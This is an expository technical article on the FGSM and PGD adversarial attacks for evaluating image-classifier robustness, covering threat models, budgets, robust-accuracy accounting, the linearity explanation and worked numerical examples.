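# FGSM and PGD as tests of classifier robustness, and how their strength differs between images, text and other inputs

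## What an attack measures: classifiers, budgets and robust accuracy

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) find adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Both use the gradient of the classifier's loss to choose changes that increase the loss. FGSM takes a single step, while PGD takes many smaller steps and returns to the permitted range whenever a step leaves it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced FGSM, and *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the usual test for image classifiers. Researchers run these attacks on a trained model to estimate how robust it is. They commonly treat FGSM as the fast baseline and PGD as the stronger reference, a convention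 still used in *Evasion Attacks* (2026). The usefulness of the estimate depends on what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows, and how researchers count successes.

### Scores, loss and two gradients

A classifier takes an input $x$, for instance a list of pixel values, and returns one number for each class. These numbers are its scores, or logits, and its answer is the class with the highest score. A function called softmax turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

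$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If $y$ is the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is $L = -\log p_y$. It is close to zero when the model puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Suppose a classifier chooses between cat, dog and bird, and gives a photograph of a cat the scores 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss is 0.41. If a change to the photograph swaps the first two scores, the answer becomes "dog" and the loss rises to 1.41.

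The loss depends on the model's weights, written $\theta$, as well as on the input, so it has a gradient with respect to each. Training holds the images fixed, computes $\nabla_\theta L$, and moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attack holds the weights fixed, computes $\nabla_x L$, and moves the pixels in a direction that raises it. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients in neural networks, delivers both. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out the input gradient for the cross-entropy loss, which one can rearrange as a sum over the wrong classes:

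$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left( \nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y \right)$$

Each term pushes one incorrect class's score up and the correct class's score down. The terms for the incorrect classes with the highest predicted probabilities get the most weight. The result has one entry per pixel value, and a positive entry means that slightly brightening that pixel would raise the loss.

### The threat model

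A threat model sets limits on the attacker. Without them the task is trivial, since anyone can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends that a threat model state the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack).

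A set of permitted changes defines the attacker's capabilities. For images, the permitted inputs usually form a ball around the original. The L∞ ball of radius ε contains every input in which no feature differs from the original by more than ε. The L2 ball contains every input whose straight-line distance from the original is at most ε. In both cases, the pixels must also stay within the valid range.

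The L∞ and L2 balls allow different changes to an image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and two common budgets for it are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. An attacker who shifts every number by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An attacker with the L2 budget could instead change a single number by 0.5, about sixteen times the L∞ limit. For inputs made of yes-or-no features, Carlini and colleagues suggest L0, which counts how many features change.

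Most of the evidence on images comes from three datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. ImageNet, in the version used for these tests, contains much larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

The same budget can appear in three notations, because image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, while networks often receive that value divided by 255. An author may give ε as a decimal on the scale from 0 to 1 (about 0.031), as a fraction over 255 (8/255), or as a number on the scale from 0 to 255 (8). Multiplying either of the first two by 255 gives the third.

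| Data set and usual L∞ budget | Scale 0 to 1 | As n/255 | Scale 0 to 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 76.5/255 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 8/255 | 8 |
| ImageNet | 0.016 | 4/255 | 4 |

Mądry and colleagues use two notations in one paper, giving ε as 0.3 for MNIST, on a scale from 0 to 1, and as 8 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 255. The MNIST attacker can therefore change each pixel by nearly ten times as much as the CIFAR-10 attacker, but a reader who misses the switch will think the CIFAR-10 attacker is much stronger. Preprocessing can add another scale. The best-known picture in Goodfellow and colleagues, a panda that a network misclassifies as a gibbon, has ε = 0.007. That is one brightness level of the original file after the network's conversion to real numbers; on the scale from 0 to 1, one level is 0.004.

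These values are conventional but not arbitrary. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses thresholds small enough that the true label should stay the same. MNIST tolerates a large budget because its pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so a person can still read the digit. But at ε = 0.5 on the scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can do better than guessing. Real attackers also don't have to stay within a norm ball. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the norm-ball model as a minimum test, because a classifier that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions too.

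Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the target model. A white-box attack uses the target's own parameters and gradients. A transfer attack uses gradients from a substitute model to create examples that often fool the target as well. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly. Seven-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 50.0% when run on the network itself, to 64.2% when run on an independently trained copy, and only to 86.0% when run on a copy trained on ordinary images. A model that withstands white-box attackers will also withstand less informed ones, but the reverse does not hold, so robustness evaluations normally give the attacker full access.

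### From a search problem to a percentage

With the permitted set of changes written as $S$, the attacker's problem for one image is

$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

The attacker wants a wrong answer but maximizes the loss instead, because the loss changes smoothly, while the answer flips abruptly from right to wrong and gives no useful gradient. A large increase in loss doesn't always produce a wrong answer. If the probability of the correct class drops from 0.99 to 0.55, the loss rises about sixtyfold and the answer is still right. For a neural network, the loss also has many separate peaks within the ball, so moving uphill from one point may not lead to the highest peak. FGSM and PGD are both approximate ways of maximizing the loss within the ball.

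Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Ideally, researchers would also report the share that it classifies correctly under every permitted change, which *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls true robust accuracy. Computing that number exactly is NP-hard even for very simple networks, as Croce and colleagues note, so researchers instead run an attack and report the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly afterwards. Most papers call this share "robust accuracy", but the term is incomplete unless the paper also states the attack, the norm and ε.

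In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports that the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard for L∞ changes of 8/255 average 87.5% clean and 53.4% robust accuracy. The most robust model reaches 93.6% clean and 75.3% robust accuracy, while the best model trained without regard to attacks has 99.5% clean accuracy. For 30 ImageNet models at 4/255, the averages are 73.1% clean and 46.7% robust.

A single ε can also mislead about which model is better, because some models lose accuracy faster than others as the budget grows. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing the L2 budget from its standard value moved 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models by at least five places in the ranking.

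### Why a failed attack proves nothing

A successful attack produces a counterexample that anyone can check by running the model on the changed image. If an attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist within the budget, because the search may have missed it. Robust accuracy measured under any attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Similarly, *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) treats the loss an attack reaches as a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

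For small networks, an exact solver can show how many vulnerable images PGD misses. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, translated a network into linear constraints with yes-or-no variables and had a solver search the whole L∞ ball around each image. The solver either found an adversarial example or proved that none existed. On an MNIST network trained and tested at ε = 0.1, 4.38% of the test images were vulnerable (counting those the network already got wrong), and PGD found 4.11%, missing 27 of the 10,000 test images. On a network of the same design trained and tested at ε = 0.4, 48.98% were vulnerable and PGD found 39.22%. An estimate of that network's robust accuracy based on PGD alone would have been about 61%, when the true figure was 51%.

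Exact answers of this kind take too much computation for large networks. Less demanding verification methods can still prove some images safe, and the share of proven images is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. This is sometimes close to the upper bound that attacks give. For one MNIST model trained with such proofs in mind, Croce and Hein cite a verified 93.32% and obtained 93.96% with their own attacks, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. For most models the proven share is far too low to be of much use, so Croce and colleagues leave it off their leaderboard. That leaves only the upper bound, and Scionis and colleagues point out that a high value may come from a strong defence or from a weak attack.

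### Counting the successes

Suppose a model correctly classifies 100 images. A weak attack makes it misclassify 40 of them, and a stronger attack makes it misclassify 70. Its robust accuracy is 60% under the weak attack and 30% under the strong one. The model is vulnerable on at least 70 images, and the weak attack's failures are not evidence of robustness, so averaging the two figures to get 45% would be a mistake.

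Even 30% may be too high. Suppose 5 of the 40 images that the weak attack succeeds on are not among the stronger attack's 70. Then 75 images have a known adversarial example, and the robust accuracy to report is 25%. If all 40 were among the 70, it would still be 30%. The results for each image, not just the totals, are needed to tell which case applies.

Carlini and colleagues put this rule into a formula. Let $c(a,x)$ be 1 if the model is still right about image $x$ after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. The number to report is

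$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x} \; \min_{a} \; c(a,x)$$

which takes the worst outcome for each image first and averages afterwards. It can never exceed the robust accuracy under the best single attack.

In practice, combining attacks lowers measured accuracy by between zero and several percentage points compared with the strongest single attack. Croce and Hein ran four attacks on a CIFAR-10 defence with a clean accuracy of 79.28%. Individually, the attacks left accuracy at 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%, so the third had no effect. Accuracy was 18.50% when an image counted as correct only if it withstood all four attacks. The paper that proposed the defence had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%.

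Many papers instead report an attack success rate, which depends on which inputs are included in the denominator. Suppose the 100 images came from a test set of 125, and the model misclassified the other 25 without any attack. Clean accuracy is 80%. The attacks turned 75 of the 100 correctly classified images into errors, so the success rate is 75% and robust accuracy is 25 out of 125, or 20%. An author who also counts the 25 initial errors as successes will report a success rate of 80% for the same model and attacks. Carlini and colleagues observe that papers differ on whether the original input must be classified correctly, so two success rates are comparable only if both papers specify which inputs they counted.

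### Training against the attack

Attacks also serve to build more robust models. In adversarial training, the model learns from adversarial examples made afresh against its current version, as Goodfellow and colleagues already did with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues gave the idea its general form:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem described above. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it fits the weights to the worst permitted version of each image instead of the original. If one could solve the inner problem exactly, a low enough final loss on an image would guarantee that no permitted change to it fools the model. In practice, training uses FGSM or PGD to approximate the solution, which, as Tjeng and colleagues point out, gives only a lower bound on the worst-case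 loss. Training can lower that bound by making the model robust, but it can also lower it through gradient masking, in which the model's gradients become distorted so that the attack used in training misses adversarial examples that still exist.

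## The single-step attack: FGSM

The attacker's problem, maximising a neural network's loss over an L∞ ball, is hard. FGSM simplifies it by replacing the loss with a linear approximation, whose maximum over the same ball takes only a few lines of algebra to find.

### Deriving the step

Write $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ for the gradient of the loss at the original input. For a small change $\delta$,

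$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\delta$, so the attacker only has to make the sum as large as possible while keeping every $\delta_i$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$. The limit applies to each feature separately, which means the attacker can choose each $\delta_i$ without regard to the others. Where $g_i$ is positive the best choice is $+\varepsilon$, and where it is negative the best choice is $-\varepsilon$. The result is

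$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g)$$

and the predicted rise in the loss is $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, or $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$.

For an input with three features, a loss gradient of (0.5, −2, 0.01) and ε = 0.1, FGSM changes the features by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), for a predicted rise in loss of 0.251. The third feature contributes only 0.001 of that rise, but it moves as far as the others because an L∞ budget limits each feature separately, so moving one doesn't reduce how far the others can move. FGSM therefore changes nearly every pixel of an image by the full ε.

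Implementations then clip the result to the valid pixel range. The clipped result still solves the linear problem, because each pixel's permitted values still form an interval and the best value is still the endpoint in the direction of the gradient's sign.

In an L2 ball the features share one budget, and spending it on the third feature would be wasteful. The best change then points along the gradient itself:

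$$\delta = \varepsilon \, \frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert_2}$$

In the example, this gives roughly (0.024, −0.097, 0.0005) and a predicted rise of 0.206. Many authors call this version the fast gradient method, or FGM. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* (2026) uses it as the baseline attack on neural networks that decode noisy transmissions. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) derive both versions from one rule: to first order, an attack of size ε in the $L_p$ norm raises the loss by ε times the $L_q$ norm of the gradient, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The derivation needs only an input made of real numbers, so researchers also apply the step to embeddings, the vectors that text models use to represent words.

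Computing the step takes one forward pass through the network to obtain the loss and one backward pass to obtain the gradient. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, call FGSM the "fast" method for this reason. Checking whether the changed input fools the model takes one more forward pass.

### Why the step is exact for logistic regression

Logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, computes a score $z = w \cdot x + b$ and turns it into a probability $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ for class +1. If the correct class is $y$, either +1 or −1, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-yz})$. FGSM maximizes this loss exactly within its budget, even though the loss is not linear in the input. The loss always rises when $yz$ falls, and $yz$ is linear in $x$, so the best attack lowers $yz$ as far as the budget allows. The FGSM step does this, lowering $yz$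 by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$. Moving the input changes the gradient's length but not the signs of its entries, and FGSM uses only the signs.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. At ε = 0.25, FGSM raised the error rate to 99%. The method is no longer exact for linear models with more than two classes, because each class has its own weight vector and usually no single change lines up with all of them.

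The linear case also shows how small changes to each pixel can add up to a large effect. If the $n$ weights have a mean absolute value of $m$, then $\lVert w \rVert_1 = mn$ and the attack shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. An MNIST digit has $n = 784$ pixels. With $m = 0.02$ and ε = 0.25, the shift is 0.25 × 0.02 × 784 = 3.92. If an image has a score of 2, the model's confidence in the correct class is 0.88. The attack lowers the score to −1.92 and the confidence to 0.13. If the attacker instead chose each pixel's direction at random, most of the effects would cancel. With all weights of size 0.02, the typical shift would be 0.25 × 0.02 × √784, or 0.14, leaving the confidence near 0.87.

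Goodfellow and colleagues concluded from this formula that high-dimensional inputs should be especially vulnerable, because the L∞ size of the change stays fixed as $n$ grows, while its effect on the score can grow in proportion to $n$. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score itself grows too. With four times as many pixels and weights of the same size, the shift in the example would be 15.68, but the original score would be about 8 instead of 2. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine, another standard linear classifier, at each size. Fooling either classifier on 99% of the test digits took almost the same average change per pixel, about 0.16.

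Simon-Gabriel and colleagues find that input size matters for ordinary networks, but less than the original argument suggested. Engineers normally initialise a network with weights that shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, which keeps the scores at a stable size. The shift $\varepsilon m n$ then grows as $\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of pixels doubles it. They prove this for a wide class of networks before training. In experiments they found the same growth after training, though it fades as they penalise large gradients more heavily. That may explain the difference from Tanay and Griffin, who also found that regularisation (a penalty that discourages large weights) weakens adversarial examples in linear classifiers.

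### The 2014 results and the linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues then applied the same step to models for which it is only an approximation, including maxout networks and radial basis function (RBF) networks. Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. An RBF network is confident only about inputs near a learned centre.

| Model | Data | ε | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
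|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The CIFAR-10 budget applies to rescaled images, so it is not a tenth of the brightness range. All four models were small and undefended, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest. The new finding in 2014 was that an attack needing so little computation worked at all. Earlier researchers had found adversarial examples by a much slower optimisation, and had conjectured that the examples lay in rare pockets created by the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

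Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Designers choose components such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. An attack that works on a linear model should then work on the network too. As further evidence, they moved an MNIST image along its FGSM direction and plotted a maxout network's ten class scores. The scores followed straight segments, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in small pockets. Linearity could also explain why different models make the same mistakes. On adversarial examples that fooled both a maxout network and a softmax classifier, the two chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the much less linear RBF network,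 the figure was 54.3%.

Linearity can't fully explain adversarial examples, because some linear classifiers have none. Tanay and Griffin constructed images whose left half was noise and whose right half was either all black or all white. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise. To change its answer, an attacker had to turn the black half grey and then white, at which point a person would change their answer too.

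Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the assumption of linearity. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. Their algorithm finds every border that a straight line crosses. The line between an image and its FGSM counterpart crossed many regions, whereas both would lie in the same region if the assumption held in its strictest form. For an ordinary network, the line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions as a line of the same length in a random direction. For about a quarter of the images, it crossed no more than the random line did.

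Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledge that the linear explanation could hold even if the path crosses many borders, as long as the slope barely changes from one region to the next. So they compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path. The average difference was more than 250%, far too large for the linear approximation to be accurate.

FGSM can still succeed on such a network, because the loss only has to rise enough along one path, even if the gradient varies widely in other directions. FGSM's success is therefore weaker evidence that networks are linear. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that one gradient step is enough for some networks with random weights, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves this for deeper networks and other activation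 functions.

Another problem with the "too linear" diagnosis is that robust networks are more linear than ordinary ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that training on adversarial examples greatly reduced the curvature of the loss around test images. Networks they trained with a penalty on curvature instead also became much more robust. A linear loss is dangerous only if it is steep. The arithmetic of $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$, in which many small slopes add up to a large change, is the part of the linear explanation that holds up best.

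### The error of the linear approximation

For a loss with continuous second derivatives, Taylor's theorem gives the error exactly. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) uses this form to bound how far a network's output can move:

$$L(x+\delta) = L(x) + g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H(x+\xi)\, \delta$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input, and $x+\xi$ is some point between $x$ and $x+\delta$. Substituting the FGSM step $\delta = \varepsilon s$, with $s = \operatorname{sign}(g)$, gives

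$$L(x+\varepsilon s) - L(x) = \varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 \, s^\top H s$$

The predicted gain is proportional to ε and the error to ε², so if the curvature stays the same, halving ε halves the gain and quarters the error. One step is therefore most reliable when ε is small and the loss curves little along the path.

If the curvature along the step is positive, the loss rises by more than FGSM predicts, although another direction might raise it further. The step can overshoot a peak if the curvature is negative. Suppose $\lVert g \rVert_1 = 100$ and $s^\top H s = -5000$ along the whole path. A step of size $t$ then raises the loss by $100t - 2500t^2$, which peaks at 1.0 when $t = 0.02$. A full step of 0.031, the usual CIFAR-10 budget, raises the loss by only 0.7, and a step of 0.04 doesn't raise it at all.

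Real models show the same pattern. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tested a model that had lost its robustness during FGSM training. Its accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. The effect is milder on ordinary ImageNet networks. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, report that FGSM error rates stayed between about 63% and 69% for every ε from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale. An evaluator can partly avoid this weakness by trying several step sizes up to ε and keeping the worst outcome for each image.

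FGSM also tends to step where the approximation is poor, for two reasons. First, it normally goes to a corner of the L∞ ball, which is as far from the original as a permitted input can be, at an L2 distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that changes with a smaller L2 length have a smaller linearisation error. Second, the loss tends to curve most along the gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the alignment between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found an average of 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

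Within each linear region of a ReLU network, the second derivatives of the scores are zero. The scores bend only at the borders between regions, so the Hessian at a single point misses most of the curvature. Researchers instead compare gradients a finite distance apart. Andriushchenko and Flammarion use the cosine between the gradient at $x$ and the gradient at a random point in the ball. This equals 1 if the loss is linear throughout the ball and is near 0 if the two gradients are almost unrelated.

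A bound in Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, connects the approximation error to the strength of the attack. They define γ as the largest gap between the true loss and its linear approximation anywhere in the ball:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left| L(x+\delta) - L(x) - g \cdot \delta \right|$$

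No attack can then raise the loss by more than $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 + \gamma$, however many steps it takes. FGSM raises it by at least $\varepsilon \lVert g \rVert_1 - \gamma$, so it falls short of the best possible attack by at most 2γ. For CIFAR-10 networks adversarially trained with four or more gradient steps, Qin and colleagues measured γ at around 0.1, so FGSM should come within a few tenths of the maximum loss. For networks trained with only one or two steps, γ was around 10. A guarantee of coming within about 20 of the maximum is useless, since the correct class's probability falls to one half at a loss of just 0.7.

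Measurements on other networks also show that robust training makes the loss more linear. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) compared three ImageNet models on 10,000 images, and the two robust ones had linearisation errors about a hundred times smaller than the ordinary one's. This can greatly narrow the gap between FGSM and PGD. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network at ε = 4/255 before and after a short period of training on adversarial examples. Before this training, accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM but 0.2% under PGD with 20 steps, so FGSM was a very poor guide to the network's robustness. Afterwards it was a reasonable guide, with accuracy at 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD.

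Finding γ requires the kind of search that FGSM is meant to avoid. Teymourian and colleagues use a check that takes less computation. They compute the gradient again at the attacked input and take its cosine with the original gradient. A cosine near zero means the gradient changed direction along the step, so FGSM may have missed stronger attacks. A high cosine is weaker evidence that it did not, because it concerns only one point in the ball.

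### Aiming at the least likely class

FGSM is untargeted, and on ImageNet, which has many similar classes, the resulting errors can be trivial. In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin and colleagues give the example of mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They therefore aimed at the class that the model considers least likely for the original image, $y_{LL} = \arg\min_k p_k$, which is usually very different from the true one. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, call the one-step version Step-LL:

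$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big)$$

The minus sign is there because the attacker wants to lower the loss computed with $y_{LL}$ as the correct label. Step-LL takes the same amount of computation as FGSM. Because it never uses the true label, it also prevents label leaking, in which a model trained on FGSM examples learns to infer the correct label from the perturbation. Tramèr and colleagues introduced another variant, R+FGSM, which takes a small random step before computing the gradient.

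An attack that aims at an unlikely class can succeed without reaching it, since any wrong answer lowers accuracy. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues ran Step-LL, an attack of this kind, on an ordinary ImageNet network with a clean accuracy of 78.4%. With ε measured on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, accuracy fell to 30.8% at ε = 2 and 27.2% at both ε = 4 and ε = 8, then rose to 29.5% at ε = 16. A perfect attack would never get weaker as ε grew, so the rise must come from the linear approximation.

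Tramèr and colleagues compared the single-step attack Step-LL with an iterative attack on a network of the same design. On average, Step-LL reached only about 19% of the loss that the iterative attack did. The network's error rate under Step-LL was still 69.6%, because an ordinary network gives a wrong answer long before its loss reaches the maximum.

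## The iterative attack: PGD

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original input, and takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's signs. An iterative attack takes a short step, computes the gradient again at the new point, and repeats, so it can change direction as the gradient changes. Each extra step requires another forward and backward pass through the network.

Kurakin and colleagues proposed an attack of this kind, the basic iterative method (BIM), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. Mądry and colleagues observed that it is essentially projected gradient descent, a standard method for constrained optimisation, applied to the negative of the loss. The attack is called "descent" because it raises the loss by lowering its negative. Mądry and colleagues ran the method from random starting points, and most researchers now mean this version when they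 write PGD.

### The algorithm

The evaluator chooses a budget ε, a step size α, a number of steps $k$ and a number of starts $r$. For an image $x$ with correct class $y$, the L∞ attack then runs as follows.

1. Draw a random number between −ε and ε for each pixel and add it to the image, keeping the result within the valid range. This is the starting point $x^0$. BIM starts at $x$ itself.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point $x^t$.
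3. Raise every pixel whose gradient entry is positive by α, and lower every pixel whose entry is negative by α.
4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Clip every pixel to the valid range.
6. If the model now gives a wrong answer, stop and record a success. Otherwise return to line 2, up to $k$ times.
7. If all $k$ steps fail, begin again from a new random point, up to $r$ starts in total. The image counts as robust only if every run fails.

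Lines 2 to 5 make up the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

where Π stands for the return to the permitted set. In an L∞ ball this is simple, because each pixel has its own interval. For pixels on the 0–255 scale, Kurakin and colleagues write it as

$$\min\{255,\; x_i+\varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i-\varepsilon,\; x'_i\}\}$$

where $x'_i$ is the pixel's value after the step. Take a pixel with an original value of 250, ε = 8 and α = 2. Its interval in the ball runs from 242 to 258, but the valid range ends at 255. An upward step from 254 gives 256, and clipping brings it back to 255.

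For an L2 budget, Mądry and colleagues step along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length. If the total change δ is longer than ε, the projection shrinks it to $\varepsilon\,\delta/\lVert\delta\rVert_2$.

FGSM uses the sign of the gradient because the sign solves its linear problem exactly. PGD takes many steps, so it could in principle use the raw gradient instead. Mądry and colleagues kept the sign because it moves every pixel by exactly α, whatever the gradient's size, which makes the step size easier to choose. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) compared the two kinds of step on a robust CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255. Seven signed steps took 86.9% of pixels to the edge of their interval, while seven raw-gradient steps took only 59.1% there and hardly moved many of the others. More pixels at the edge do not always make a stronger attack, though. A modified raw-gradient method from the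 same paper took 70.6% of pixels to the edge and still lowered accuracy further than PGD did.

Authors use the names BIM and PGD loosely. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used software package, lists them as separate attacks, but its PGD has an optional random start, and without it the two are the same. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, use the name PGD for an attack that starts at the original image. To tell which attack a paper ran, a reader therefore has to check the starting point as well as the name.

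PGD with $k$ steps and $r$ random starts needs up to $k \times r$ gradient computations per image, while FGSM needs one. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, uses settings typical of current practice: 20 steps of size 0.25ε and three random starts, keeping the worst result for each image. This takes up to 60 gradients per image, or 600,000 for a test set of 10,000. Authors often write such settings as PGD-$k$ × $r$, but this notation can understate the number of gradients. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), PGD-10 × 5 means five restarts at each of two step sizes, so an image can take 100 gradients. That paper also includes the single-step result among the candidates and keeps the strongest, so its PGD, unlike ordinary PGD, can never be weaker than its single-step attack.

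### An example with two features

Suppose an input has two features, and an attacker may change them by $a$ and $b$, with $|a|$ and $|b|$ at most ε. Let the loss be

$$L(a,b) = a + b - 3ab$$

Unlike cross-entropy, this loss can be negative, but adding 5 would make it nonnegative without affecting anything below. Its gradient is $(1-3b,\; 1-3a)$.

At the original input, where $a = b = 0$, the gradient is (1, 1). FGSM therefore raises both features by ε, and the loss becomes $2\varepsilon - 3\varepsilon^2$. With ε = 1, the linear approximation gives a loss of 2 at the point (1, 1), but the actual loss there is −1, lower than the starting loss of 0. The highest loss in the ball is 3, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

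FGSM fails here because of the term $-3ab$. Raising either feature alone increases the loss, but raising one reduces the benefit of raising the other, and once $a$ exceeds 1/3, raising $b$ lowers the loss. FGSM chooses each feature's direction as if the other were fixed. The linear approximation also can't identify (1, −1) as the right answer, because its predicted gain there is 1 − 1 = 0.

FGSM finds the best attack when ε is at most 1/3. Neither entry of the gradient can then become negative anywhere in the ball, so raising both features as far as possible maximizes the loss. At ε = 0.3, FGSM reaches a loss of 0.33, while the point (0.3, −0.3) gives only 0.27. At ε = 0.5, FGSM reaches only 0.25, while the point (0.5, −0.5) gives the maximum of 0.75. The function has the same curvature everywhere, but the curvature makes FGSM miss the maximum only when the budget is large enough.

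We now run PGD at ε = 1 with α = 0.25, once from the original input and once from the point (0.4, −0.1), which a random start might produce.

| Step | Start at (0, 0) | Loss | Start at (0.4, −0.1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.4, −0.1) | 0.42 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.31 | (0.65, −0.35) | 0.98 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | (0.9, −0.6) | 1.92 |
| 3 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.31 | (1, −0.85) | 2.70 |
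| 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | (1, −1) | 3 |

From the original input, PGD does better than FGSM but never gets near the maximum. At (0.5, 0.5) both gradient entries are negative, so the attack steps back to (0.25, 0.25), where both are positive, and it alternates between these two points forever. Other step sizes don't help, because the two features start equal and always receive the same step. The attack therefore stays on the line $a = b$, where the loss never exceeds 1/3. An implementation that returns the last point instead of the best one visited gets a slightly worse result after two steps than after one.

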